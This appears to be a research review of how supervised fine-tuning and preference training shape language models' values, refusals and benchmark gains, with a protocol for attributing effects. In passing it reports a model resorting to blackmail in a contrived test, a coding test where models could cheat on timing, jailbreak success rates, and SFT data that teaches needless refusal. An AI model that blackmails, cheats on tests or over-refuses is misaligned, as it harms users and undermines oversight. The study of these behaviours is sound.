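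The reverse, with the checkpoint's responses always chosen, also did worse than the mixture, at 23.37. *AIR* suggests that responses from a single SFT model are so similar that training picks up superficial patterns in them. If the chosen response always comes from the same source, the model can learn to recognise that source without learning what makes a response better.

This collapse comes from the combination of dataset and checkpoint. A different model could train on the same pairs without having written the rejected responses. Comparing the trained model with the untreated checkpoint would still make the entire collapse look like an effect of the dataset, so papers should state which models wrote the responses and whether the starting checkpoint was one of them.

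### Values set by earlier supervised fine-tuning

Using the developer's SFT checkpoint, if one exists, instead of the final instruct model may do little to avoid these problems when the experiment is about values, since SFT set most of the stances in the small open models that Bhatia and colleagues trained. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Engels, Conmy, Chughtai and Nanda, 2026), an informal research update from Google DeepMind, reports a related pattern in commercial models.

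One team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, trained them on Gemini's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, and compared them with the production models, which also go through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests included moral dilemmas for AI systems, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a coding task in which the model could cheat on a timing test. The team also ran 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of Google's AI Studio through the models and used automatic raters to look for unwanted behaviours. Results for the SFT-only and production models were "remarkably similar" across the evaluations, and the team concluded that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties.

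If the same holds for an open model, its SFT checkpoint already has most of the safety behaviour of the finished assistant. Preference training on either one has to shift established tendencies, so the data's effect may look small. Comparing with an untreated control subtracts the trait's starting level, but it can't show how much the same data would have changed the model before the developer's SFT.

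The update does not extend its claim to other model families, and readers raised good objections in the comments. One asked how the models scored after pretraining alone. Without those scores, the experiment can't show how much of the result comes from pretraining and how much from SFT. Another suggested that Google's safety training after SFT might be weak, in which case a developer with stronger methods would see a larger difference between the two checkpoints.

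Going back to the base model removes values that came from SFT but not those that came from pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that descriptions of AI in pretraining text affect how aligned the resulting model is, and that post-training weakens this effect without eliminating it.

### Starting from an open SFT checkpoint

Many careful studies compromise by starting from an SFT checkpoint whose training data anyone can inspect and search for overlap. *AIR*, for example, starts from the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint to compare methods of building preference data, and the choice works well for that purpose.

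Before DPO, the checkpoint averaged 34.03 on five benchmarks. DPO on ordinary preference data raised this to 40.37, and DPO on data built with all of the study's recommendations raised it to 45.68. Both runs used 14,000 pairs and the same starting weights, so the checkpoint's initial score cancels out of the 5.31-point difference between them. The checkpoint also had plenty of room to improve on the chat benchmark ArenaHard, where its score rose from 13.8 to 30.2 with ordinary data and to 38.9 with data that followed all the recommendations.

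Open training data lets a team check for overlap, but the team still has to run the check. Overlap is also possible within *AIR*. Its main prompts come from ShareGPT and UltraFeedback, and UltraFeedback draws partly on ShareGPT. When the study repeated key experiments with UltraFeedback's instructions, it may have tested some of the same material again.

That repeat also used a different model to rate the responses, but it kept the same starting checkpoint, even though some of the study's recommendations depend on the checkpoint. The best pairs combined one response from the starting model with one from another model, and they beat pairs made only from other models' responses by 1.38 points. If another team trains Qwen on the finished dataset, the Tulu responses no longer come from the starting model. The recommendation might still be right, but the team would have to generate new responses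 with Qwen to follow it.

An open SFT checkpoint can also have strong refusals and little room to improve on safety. SFT alone brought the Tülu 2 checkpoint close to the maximum score on Ivison and colleagues' safety tests. Knowing where those refusals came from doesn't create more room for improvement or stop new training from weakening them. This problem affects *AIR* much less than it would affect a study of refusal with the same set-up, because *AIR*'s benchmarks measure instruction following, reasoning, coding and chat quality.

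Published SFT data may also carry traits that are hard to find by reading it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a follow-up from June 2026, tested this with 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's open SFT data. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts several times, changing only which models wrote the responses. The published responses came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the replacements came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

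After normal Gemini SFT, Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, and it resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both behaviors persisted after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses to the Olmo prompts, but not after training on the published responses. Training on the other replacement responses also moved the model's scores toward those of the model that had written them. A third trait, expressing distress when a user repeatedly tells the model it is wrong, depended much less on the source of the responses.

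The researchers then tried to find the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two sets of responses mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses with the published ones on only those prompts removed the confusion about the year, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and 540 prompts that led to roleplay. Using Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts involving refusals, less than 1% of the data, could also raise the blackmail rate.

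These results are preliminary and come from one base model, but they cast doubt on treating a checkpoint as a neutral starting point because a team found nothing about the trait it is studying in the SFT data. The models that wrote the SFT responses may have gone through preference optimization, so a checkpoint can inherit the effects of that training without having had a preference stage of its own. For example, the responses in WildChat come from GPT-3.5, and Bhatia and colleagues give this as the likely reason training on WildChat makes models more neutral.

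A team with an open dataset and the base model can test for this. It can repeat the SFT stage with the same prompts but responses from a different model, apply the same preference data to both checkpoints, and see whether the measured effect changes.

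## Teaching a base model to follow instructions without deciding the result

Starting from the base model removes the developer's post-training, but it also removes most of the ability to hold a conversation. Preference pairs restore that ability poorly, so the team usually has to run its own SFT stage first. The examples in that stage can shape the result as much as the preference data does. The team is still better off than with an instruct model, because it can read and change these examples.

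### The cold-start problem

A preference pair compares two answers, but a base model may give most of its probability to text that isn't an answer. Suppose only 2% of a base model's continuations of a request are answers, half of them cautious and half reckless, and the rest are text such as further questions and forum chatter. Preference training that multiplies the odds of a cautious answer over a reckless one by 49 would raise cautious answers from 1% of continuations to just under 2%, because no pair compares an answer with a non-answer. If SFT had first raised the share of answers to 98%, still evenly split, the same training would raise cautious answers from 49% to 96%.

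The example simplifies real training, where making one answer more likely can also make others more likely. But it shows why a dataset can look useless on a base model and powerful after a little SFT. Researchers call this the cold-start problem.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided fixed budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between SFT and preference training. They did over 1,000 training runs, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics separately. DPO applied directly to the smaller Llama base models (1 and 3 billion parameters) brought little or no improvement on any task. With more data, the 8-billion-parameter model eventually got better at summarizing and following instructions, but only modestly better at mathematics. SFT gave steady gains on all three base models.

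Raghavendra and colleagues compared using 10%, 1% and none of a total of 10,000 examples for SFT. Using less than 10% for SFT improved results on mathematics benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by 15 to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually.

They also read 50 of each model's GSM8K responses. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when instructed to give numbered reasoning in a set format. DPO on 10,000 pairs produced some step-by-step reasoning but didn't teach the model the format, while a model first trained on 1,000 SFT examples did use it. Lowering β, which lets DPO move the model further from the reference model, helped only slightly.

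The SFT examples came from the same task as the preference pairs, so the 1,000 worked solutions demonstrated exactly what the test rewarded. That suits a study of how to spend an annotation budget, but it is a problem for a team studying the effect of preference data. In a study of refusal, it would be like training the model on 1,000 good refusals and then asking how much a preference dataset teaches it about refusing. The result therefore shows that a few examples can teach a format, but not how many examples unrelated to the trait would be enough to do so. Raghavendra and colleagues also left out general-purpose preference datasets such as UltraFeedback, which are often what a team wants to measure.

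### Two SFT datasets, two sets of values

The obvious alternative, SFT on a popular general dataset, may itself change the trait being measured, even if the conversations seem to have little to do with it. Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models (Llama 3 3B and 8B, and Qwen3 4B and 8B) on either WildChat or Alpaca. As described earlier, WildChat made the smaller Llama model far more neutral on immigration, while Alpaca made it somewhat more supportive.

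The datasets themselves have the same slants. Bhatia and colleagues searched each one for examples resembling their test questions and had GPT-4o classify the stance. In WildChat, 72.3% of the matching examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined more closely, 62% were refusals of some kind and 38% gave a balanced discussion. A dataset full of neutral answers is therefore a bad choice for a neutral SFT stage, because it trains the model to avoid taking a position, in WildChat's case mostly by not engaging.

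Stopping SFT early may not help much. The WildChat runs lasted about 6,000 steps, and neutrality on immigration was close to its peak after 9% of training. The researchers saved their first checkpoint at roughly that point, step 500, so the change may have happened even sooner.

Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" to the questions they gave base models but not to those they gave trained models, so part of these shifts from the base model could come from the prompt. The contrast between WildChat and Alpaca is more reliable, since both runs start from the same base model and the same prompt. The later preference results aren't affected, because they compare one trained model with another.

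### What preference training did next

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on 60,908 pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. Most of the resulting value changes were small. The two responses in a pair usually took nearly the same position and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style.

To find out whether the data or the training methods were responsible, they took 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from the same two datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one response in favour of a value and one against it for each prompt. They made one version of the data in which the supportive response was always the chosen one, and another with the labels reversed.

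DPO now had large effects. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, it raised support for immigration by 0.53 with the supportive labels and opposition by 0.46 with the reversed ones. (The paper's main text gives the 0.46 as support, but its full table lists it under opposition.) Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already leans towards and only partly shifts the model against them. Their results on abortion don't fit this well. Support rose by 0.84 and opposition by 0.90, even though opposition can't have started above 10%.

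PPO barely moved the same model's stance on immigration, and SimPO raised support by only 0.15. The researchers attribute this to PPO's penalty for leaving the reference model and to SimPO's margin, beyond which a preference pair has little further influence. But they ran DPO with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, 20 times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ they used for PPO and SimPO, so the learning rate may explain some of the apparent difference between the methods.

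Bhatia and colleagues' description of β in DPO also needs checking. They state that a smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference, but in the standard formula a smaller β permits larger changes. They describe β in the standard way for PPO, and Raghavendra and colleagues do so for DPO. The statement may be a slip, but Bhatia and colleagues report that varying β confirmed it. One possible explanation is that β also multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss, so a short run with a small β could change the model less. However, Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales gradients and would cancel most of that effect. The results above all used β = 0.1 and don't depend on which description is right, but a team shouldn't choose its own β based on this statement.

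### The same pairs after different SFT

The most useful comparison for the team is between the effects of the opposed pairs after WildChat and after Alpaca. Bhatia and colleagues give the figures in an appendix, but the two Alpaca tables, one for Llama 3 3B and one for Qwen3 4B, contain identical changes in stance for every topic and method. At least one table must be wrong, and the paper doesn't show which.

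The comparison is still partly usable, because the Alpaca figures can be set against the WildChat results for both models. These are the changes on immigration:

| SFT stage | Rise in support, DPO with supportive responses chosen | Rise in opposition, DPO with opposing responses chosen | Rise in opposition, PPO with opposing responses chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, Llama 3 3B | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
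| WildChat, Qwen3 4B | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Alpaca, one of the two models | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

If the Alpaca figures belong to either Llama or Qwen, changing the SFT dataset roughly halved DPO's effect on support and made PPO increase opposition a lot, when it had hardly increased it before. The direction of change in the middle column is unclear because 0.26 would be a decrease for Llama but an increase for Qwen.

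A ceiling could explain part of the fall in support, because Alpaca had already made models more supportive. The PPO result probably has a different cause, since PPO can reward an opposing answer only if the model sometimes writes one. DPO with supportive responses chosen lowered opposition by 0.13 after Alpaca, so the Alpaca model must have given opposing answers at least 13% of the time beforehand. After WildChat, the same training lowered opposition by only 0.02 in both models, which suggests that PPO had few opposing answers to reinforce. A team that used WildChat and PPO could have concluded that the pairs had no effect, when SFT had removed the behaviour the pairs were supposed to strengthen.

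### Filtering the SFT data

Andy Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, built an SFT stage to avoid this problem. They wanted to predict how training a model on one value changes its behaviour on others, such as whether teaching it to give honest feedback on creative writing affects its medical advice. They took their 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave.

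The researchers started from four base models: Olmo 3 7B and 32B, and Qwen3 8B and 30B-A3B. They considered public SFT checkpoints, but some of the models have none, and the existing SFT might already have shifted the values they meant to study.

For their own SFT stage, they sampled about 50,000 examples from the public Tulu 3 mixture and had another model, Qwen3.6-27B, check each one against the list of 66 values. They removed an example if the judge found that the user's message called for any of these values, or that the response showed or violated one. This is stricter than deleting only opinionated answers, and the strictness is justified because a response can teach values without stating them. If a distressed user asks a coding question and the response covers only the code, the example still teaches the model to ignore distress.

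Liu and colleagues kept 19,748 of the examples that passed, chosen so that each source had nearly the same share as in the original mixture. They needed far more candidates from some sources than from others. They sampled 10,313 examples from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, to keep 1,079, but only 1,117 from a mathematics dataset to keep 1,098. They then trained each base model for one pass over the filtered set.

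For the preference stage, they pooled 334,610 pairs from six public datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. For each value, the judge estimated the probability that someone who held that value would prefer response A, response B or neither. A pair counted as relevant to a value if the probabilities for A and B differed by at least 0.5. Many pairs were relevant to several values, so a matching algorithm assigned each pair to at most one of them. This produced sets of 4,000 pairs for 49 values, while the other 17 had too little data.

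Training a separate copy of each neutral SFT model on each set, with β = 0.1 and about 250 steps, then produced 196 DPO models. Because the pairs were selected by value, the experiment measures what a value-specific subset can teach a model, not the effect of HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback as published.

### A score that allows for the ceiling

To test the models, Liu and colleagues generated 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. A judge scored how far each response followed a given value, and the average over scenarios gives an adherence between 0 and 1. If adherence is a before training and a′ afterwards, the effect is

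(a′ − a)/(1 − a) when adherence rises, and (a′ − a)/a when it falls.

A rise therefore counts as a share of the room that was left above the starting score, and a fall as a share of the room below it. A few cases show how this compares with the measures used earlier:

| Before | After | Change in points | Shift in log-odds | Headroom-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 30 | 1.39 | 0.60 |
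| 0.90 | 0.96 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −6 | −0.54 | −0.07 |

The two rises get the same score because each closes 60% of the remaining gap. This score corrects for the ceiling, but differently from log-odds. If a dataset multiplies the odds by four from any starting point, it scores 0.23 from a start of 0.10, 0.60 from 0.50 and 0.73 from 0.90. A team that believes its data adds a constant amount in log-odds would find that this score favors checkpoints with high starting values.

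Noise distorts the adjusted score more when starting adherence is near the top of the scale. At a starting adherence of 0.90, a 6-point rise counts nine times as much as a 6-point fall. If random error produced each half of the time, the average score would be about 0.27 with no real effect. This was probably a minor problem for Liu and colleagues. In the DPO models built on Qwen3 8B, adherence to the trained value rose by an average of 0.17 in raw terms and 0.33 in the adjusted score, which suggests that starting adherence was mostly near the middle. Four versions of the score also ranked the effects in almost the same order.

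### Which model is the baseline?

The score depends on which model supplies the starting adherence a. For the DPO models, it could be the raw base model or the neutral SFT model, and Liu and colleagues don't make clear which. Their definition refers to "a base model M", which suggests the raw one. But they also say they applied DPO on top of a neutral fine-tune, which would make the SFT model the natural choice.

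The choice of baseline could make a large difference. Suppose adherence to some value is 0.30 in the raw base model, 0.50 after neutral SFT and 0.65 after DPO. DPO scores 0.30 against the SFT model but 0.50 against the raw base model, because the second score includes the gain from SFT. A value that DPO leaves at 0.50 would score zero against the SFT model but 0.29 against the raw one, so DPO training would appear to spill over to a value it didn't change.

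The ranking of the 49 preference sets on any one tested value is the same with either baseline, because all the DPO models built on the same base model share a baseline. The size of the effects is less certain. In the Qwen3 8B models, scores on values other than the trained one changed by 0.18 on average, and some of that change could come from the neutral SFT stage.

The same doubt applies to one of the study's more encouraging results, that the pattern of DPO effects was very similar in all four models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.93. This suggests that the effects of value-specific pairs carry over from one base model to another when the SFT stage is the same. But if the baseline was the raw model, every pattern also includes the effects of the shared SFT data, which would make the four look more alike.

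A team can avoid the ambiguity by reporting both baselines. *Constitutional AI from Base Models*, a personal blog post, gives a small example of why one is not enough. Its author fine-tuned the Llama 3.2 3B base model on six human-written responses (SFT), then ran DPO on 42 pairs that favoured safer answers, and repeated both steps with ten random seeds. Across the ten runs, 24 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, succeeded 88.75% of the time after SFT alone (213 of 240 attempts) and 87.92% after DPO (211 of 240). Without the SFT-only score, a reader couldn't tell that DPO had barely changed the success rate, especially since the trained models ranked 80 to 100% of the pairs correctly.

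The author concludes that SFT accounts for most of the improvement when data is scarce. But the post gives no jailbreak score for the raw base model, so the effect of SFT is unknown.

### Is any SFT data neutral?

The filtered set that Liu and colleagues used is neutral only with respect to their list of values. About 12% of it comes from WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot, datasets built to teach or test when a model should refuse. The list includes several principles about avoiding needless refusals, but the researchers dropped most principles whose opposite a normal model would refuse to act out, such as those against helping with weapons. A plain refusal of a dangerous request could therefore pass the filter. This hardly matters for their purposes, but a team studying refusal couldn't call the same data neutral.

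Another weak point is that the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, filtered the SFT data, labelled the preference pairs, wrote the test scenarios and scored the results. If it fails to detect some form of a value, examples of it may remain in the SFT data and the evaluation may not measure their effect.

Filtering the SFT data by content would not be enough even with a perfect judge, because a model can pick up habits from whichever model wrote the responses. In Google DeepMind's experiments with Olmo 3's SFT prompts, described earlier, removing the examples that seemed responsible for a trait often did not remove the trait. Nearly a tenth of the filtered Tulu 3 set is GPT-4 replies from WildChat, which can reflect GPT-4's manner without mentioning any of the 66 values.

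An SFT set probably can't be completely neutral, because any examples that teach a model to answer also teach it some way of answering. The team doesn't need complete neutrality, though. If SFT raises refusals from 20% to 40%, an SFT-only control accounts for the change. But the control can't correct for SFT that changes how strongly the model responds to the preference data, as WildChat and Alpaca seem to have done. For this experiment, an SFT set is neutral enough if replacing it with another reasonable set leaves the measured effect about the same. No filter can guarantee this, but the team can test it directly.

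### A protocol for the team

1. Filter the SFT data for the trait under study. Remove examples where the prompt calls for the trait as well as those where the response shows or violates it, and read a sample of what remains. Use a different judge from the one that will score the final models.

2. Train the base model on the filtered data once. Choose the stopping point by something unrelated to the trait, such as how often the model gives a complete answer to new prompts and then stops. Raghavendra and colleagues found 1,000 SFT examples enough to teach a format for mathematics answers, while Liu and colleagues used 19,748 for general instruction following, so it makes sense to start small and add data only if the answers remain unusable.

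3. Branch from that one checkpoint. Every preference dataset gets an identical copy, which also serves as DPO's reference model. One branch should be the control described earlier, with half of the labels swapped at random.

4. Keep one copy without preference training as the SFT-only control, and measure every gain from it with the same prompts and template. Report the raw base model's score separately, so that readers can see what SFT changed.

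5. Repeat the experiment with a second SFT set, for example the same prompts with responses from a different model. Repeat the first set with a new random seed as well, since Lu and colleagues found that nearly identical checkpoints can respond very differently to the same DPO training. If the effect changes much more between the SFT sets than between the seeds, the SFT data is helping to decide the result, and the team should report the effect separately for each set instead of averaging them.

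## The same preference data applied to base and instruction-tuned models

The cleanest test would be to train both a base model that has had neutral SFT and the developer's instruct model on the same preference pairs, then compare the gains. Most published comparisons change something besides the starting point, such as the preference pairs or the training before preference tuning.

### The "Base" and "Instruct" settings

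The best-known comparison is in *SimPO*, which tests its loss against other methods rather than measuring the effect of preference data. It uses Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two settings. In the Base setting, *SimPO* trains the base model on UltraChat-200k, an open set of chat dialogues, and then runs preference optimization on UltraFeedback, so "Base" here means an SFT model with a public history. The Instruct setting starts from the official instruct models, which the paper describes as stronger but "more opaque". It was unclear whether those models had gone through SFT alone or preference training as well.

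The researchers encouraged others to adopt these settings, and many did. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), for example, reuses both settings and calls one of its starting points "Llama-3-Base-8B-SFT". None of these comparisons starts from raw base weights. Even ORPO, which can skip SFT, did better in the *SimPO* experiments when it started from the SFT checkpoint.

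The Base setting's public history is helpful, but it isn't free of overlap, because UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from UltraChat.

The preference pairs also differ, which is a more serious problem for comparing the two settings. The Base models trained on UltraFeedback's original responses, which came from a range of other models. For the Instruct setting, the researchers kept the prompts but had each instruct model write five new responses to each one. PairRM, a model that ranks responses, then picked the best and the worst. A difference between the settings could therefore come from the starting weights or from the models that wrote or judged the responses. The researchers attribute the higher Instruct scores to both stronger starting models and better pairs. The pairs clearly matter, because results improved significantly when the researchers replaced PairRM with a stronger reward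 model.

With that caveat, these are the results for DPO on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and ArenaHard. The log-odds are calculated from the published scores.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, before and after DPO | Gain in points | Shift in log-odds | ArenaHard gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Base setting | 8.4 → 15.1 | 6.7 | 0.66 | 9.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct setting | 17.1 → 26.8 | 9.7 | 0.57 | 3.7 |
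| Llama 3 8B, Base setting | 6.2 → 18.2 | 12.0 | 1.21 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct setting | 26.0 → 40.3 | 14.3 | 0.65 | 10.3 |

The Instruct models gained more points on AlpacaEval 2. This is consistent with the argument about ceilings, because none of these models started near the top of the scale. At such low scores, the same shift in log-odds produces a larger gain in points for the model that starts higher. Measured in log-odds, the Base models gained more, and on ArenaHard they gained more in points too. Which starting point seems to benefit more from preference training therefore depends on the benchmark and on whether gains are measured in points or log-odds.

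### Method rankings across the four settings

Comparisons within a setting are much safer, because every method gets the same starting weights and the same pairs. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, report AlpacaEval 2 scores for 11 methods in all four settings, so readers can check whether the ranking from one type of starting model predicts the ranking from the other.

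Liao and colleagues describe training on UltraFeedback in both settings and tuning every method they compare against. But all 84 of their figures for the starting models and six older methods, including the MT-Bench scores, are identical to those in *SimPO*. The figures were probably taken from that earlier paper, in which case the instruct models' results for these methods still come from training on regenerated pairs.

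The table gives the gain in AlpacaEval 2 points for seven of the methods. CPO and SLiC drop the reference model and add an SFT term to the loss. IPO keeps the reference model but trains toward a fixed gap between the responses. β-DPO adjusts β according to the estimated quality of the pairs. RMiPO, which Liao and colleagues propose, adjusts SimPO's margin for each pair.

| Method | Mistral, Base | Mistral, Instruct | Llama 3, Base | Llama 3, Instruct |
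|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 1.4 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| SLiC | 2.5 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| IPO | 3.4 | 3.2 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| DPO | 6.7 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 14.3 |
| β-DPO | 7.3 | 6.5 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| SimPO | 13.1 | 15.0 | 15.8 | 18.7 |
| RMiPO | 13.9 | 21.0 | 19.0 | 23.1 |

Across all 11 methods, the rank correlation between the Base and Instruct settings is 0.85 for Mistral and 0.92 for Llama 3 (1 would mean an identical order). The correlation between Mistral and Llama 3 is 0.93 in the Base setting and 0.81 in the Instruct setting. Switching both the starting point and the preference pairs therefore changed the ranking about as much as switching the model family did. Among the six older methods, SimPO ranked first and DPO second in every setting.

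The order of the lower-ranked methods is less reliable. On Mistral, IPO beat both CPO and SLiC in the Base setting and lost to both in the Instruct setting. β-DPO also led DPO by 0.6 points in the Base setting but trailed it by 3.2 in the Instruct setting. The 0.6-point lead amounts to about five of AlpacaEval's 805 questions, so β-DPO may not have been better than DPO in the Base setting either.

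The Base results are a good guide to which method will work best on the instruct model, but not to how much a method will help. SLiC added 6.1 points to the Llama 3 SFT model and only 0.9 to the instruct model, whereas on Mistral the instruct model gained far more than the SFT model.

Rankings of datasets may well be less stable than these rankings of methods. Overlap with the developer's training can reduce the gain from one dataset without affecting the gains from others, whereas changing the loss function has no equivalent problem.

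### Preference training on raw base models

In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) trained base and instruction-tuned models on the same datasets, without a separate instruction stage for the base models. They compared LLaMA-1 with Vicuna, an assistant built on it, and Mistral 7B with its official instruct version. They used HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, a safety dataset whose harmless responses tend to be more informative. Each dataset had a helpful half and a harmless half. They trained each model on each half for 700 steps, using either SFT or DPO, and repeated every run with five seeds. To save memory, they trained small added matrices instead of all the weights.

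These are the win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval after training on the helpful halves:

| Starting model | HH-RLHF, SFT | HH-RLHF, DPO | BeaverTails, SFT | BeaverTails, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 (base) | 0.4 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Vicuna (instruct) | 3.7 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 2.4 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.5 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 15.3 |

Thakkar and colleagues conclude that base models generally align better with SFT and instruct models with DPO. The BeaverTails results fit this well. But on HH-RLHF, DPO did better than SFT for all four starting models, so the advantage of SFT on a base model depends on the dataset. One likely reason for this advantage is the cold-start problem, since SFT on the preference data also teaches a base model how to answer.

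An instruct model can already answer instructions, and further SFT can weaken some of its existing abilities. Thakkar and colleagues report that SFT on either half of BeaverTails generally made Vicuna worse. SFT on the helpful half lowered Mistral Instruct's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 53.5% to 51.9%, and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 38.5% to 37.1%. The same training raised the base model's reasoning score from 39.5% to 41.7%. DPO left the instruct model's MMLU accuracy unchanged.

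The same preference data made the instruct version of Mistral less toxic and the base version more toxic. The researchers had each model continue 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and scored the continuations with a classifier, where a higher score means less toxic. Both versions began at about 1.3. After DPO on the harmless half of BeaverTails, the instruct model rose to 3.5 and the base model fell to −3.7. A team that tested only the base model would have concluded that a dataset of harmless answers makes models more toxic.

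The researchers suspect that a base model evaluates such responses too poorly for DPO to work well. The score also fell less when they stopped compressing the frozen weights to save memory. The base model then ended at 0.6 instead of −3.7, which is still worse than with no training. LLaMA-1, also a base model, scored 3.4 after DPO on the same data. The result is therefore better evidence that DPO on raw base weights is fragile than that BeaverTails harms base models in general.

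### Gains in code that appear from only one start

Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, compared base and instruct versions of five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They had a model write several solutions to each programming task, ran the code, and built preference pairs with a passing solution as the chosen response and a failing one as the rejected response. They built other pairs for qualities such as readability and style. The paper lists one dataset of each kind for each model family, which suggests that the base and instruct versions trained on the same pairs, although it doesn't say so directly.

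Both versions went through SFT on the chosen responses before preference optimization. SFT also moves the models toward the trait that the pairs reward, because the chosen responses already demonstrate it. But Sivapiran and Uddin publish the scores after each stage, so readers can separate the effect of SFT from that of preference optimization. HumanEval measures the share of 164 programming problems that a model solves at the first attempt. CODAL uses GPT-3.5 to rate the quality of code and explanations out of 10.

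| Model and test | Untreated | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base, HumanEval | 37.2% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, HumanEval | 61.0% | 57.9% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3 8B base, CODAL | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, CODAL | 5.42 | 5.15 | 6.53 |
| CodeLlama 7B base, CODAL | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct, CODAL | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

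Llama 3 got better at solving problems only when training started from the base model, and better at writing good code only when it started from the instruction-tuned model. Either result alone would give an incomplete picture of what the training can do. The base model's CODAL score of 0.03 means that almost none of its answers earned any points, so the test could not show a difference in style. HumanEval suits a base model better because it provides the beginning of a function for the model to complete.

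The Llama 3 base model gained 15.8 points on HumanEval, 9.8 from SFT and 6.0 from DPO. Reporting only the first and last scores would make the preference comparisons seem to have added more than twice as much as they did. On the instruct model, SFT lowered the score by 3.1 points and DPO lowered it by another 1.8. But 1.8 points is only three problems out of 164, so this isn't good evidence that DPO did harm.

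CodeLlama's quality scores rose when preference training started from the base model and fell when it started from the instruction-tuned model. All of these scores are below 1 out of 10, however, so percentages exaggerate the changes. The paper highlights a 75% improvement for the CodeLlama base model after BoNBoN, but this is a rise of only 0.36 points. BoNBoN is an alternative to DPO that combines SFT on the best responses with training on best–worst pairs. Llama 3 Instruct gained 1.11 points after DPO, which is only a 20% improvement.

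The same problem affects the paper's main comparison of the two starts. On the functional tests, which measure whether code works and how fast it runs, Sivapiran and Uddin report average relative improvements of 28.8% for base models and 4.9% for instruct models. They interpret the difference as greater "plasticity" in base models, meaning that these models adapt more easily. Dividing by a low starting score would produce part of this difference even if both models had gained the same number of points. (A later summary gives 42.3% as the average improvement from both starts, apparently by mistake.)

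### The best final model and the clearest attribution

For a team choosing a model to deploy, the final scores are the relevant measure, and they are usually higher when preference training starts from an instruction-tuned model. In the SimPO settings, every method scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 in the Instruct setting than in the Base setting of the same model family. In the code experiments, starting from the instruction-tuned model also gave higher scores on most tests.

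Sivapiran and Uddin conclude that base models remained inferior after alignment, but their results include exceptions. On MBPP, another set of short programming problems, the Llama 3 base model reached 69.0% after SFT and DPO, while the instruct model scored 64.6% before that training and 63.0% after it. The CodeLlama base model likewise reached 60.8%, while its instruct version scored 54.8% before and 53.7% after.

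Longer training can make the choice of starting model less important. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) compares base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Mistral-Small-24B after the same kind of reinforcement learning. The instruct versions learned faster at first, but their average advantage at the end was only about 2%. This is roughly what the formula for the optimum predicts when the reward is strong.

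Intern-S1, an open scientific model from 2025, was planned as a continuation of Qwen3's training, so its developers also had to choose between a base and an instruct start. They tested both with a small model, fine-tuning each version either directly or after further pretraining. The instruct start was better only on a coding benchmark, and the two were about equal elsewhere. The developers suggest that much post-training only brings out abilities the base model already has. When that is the case, new fine-tuning can bring them out again from either start. The instruct model keeps an advantage where the original post-training added new skills, as they suspect it did for code.

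They also worried that an instruct model's narrower outputs would limit later reinforcement learning. On a sample of mathematics prompts, they measured an entropy of 0.19 for the fine-tuned base model and 0.15 for an instruct model that had gone through further pretraining before fine-tuning. They judged this difference small enough to fix by tuning the reinforcement learning. The trial used fine-tuning data instead of preference pairs, so it is evidence about which starting model leads to a good final model, but not about how much a model learns from a preference dataset.

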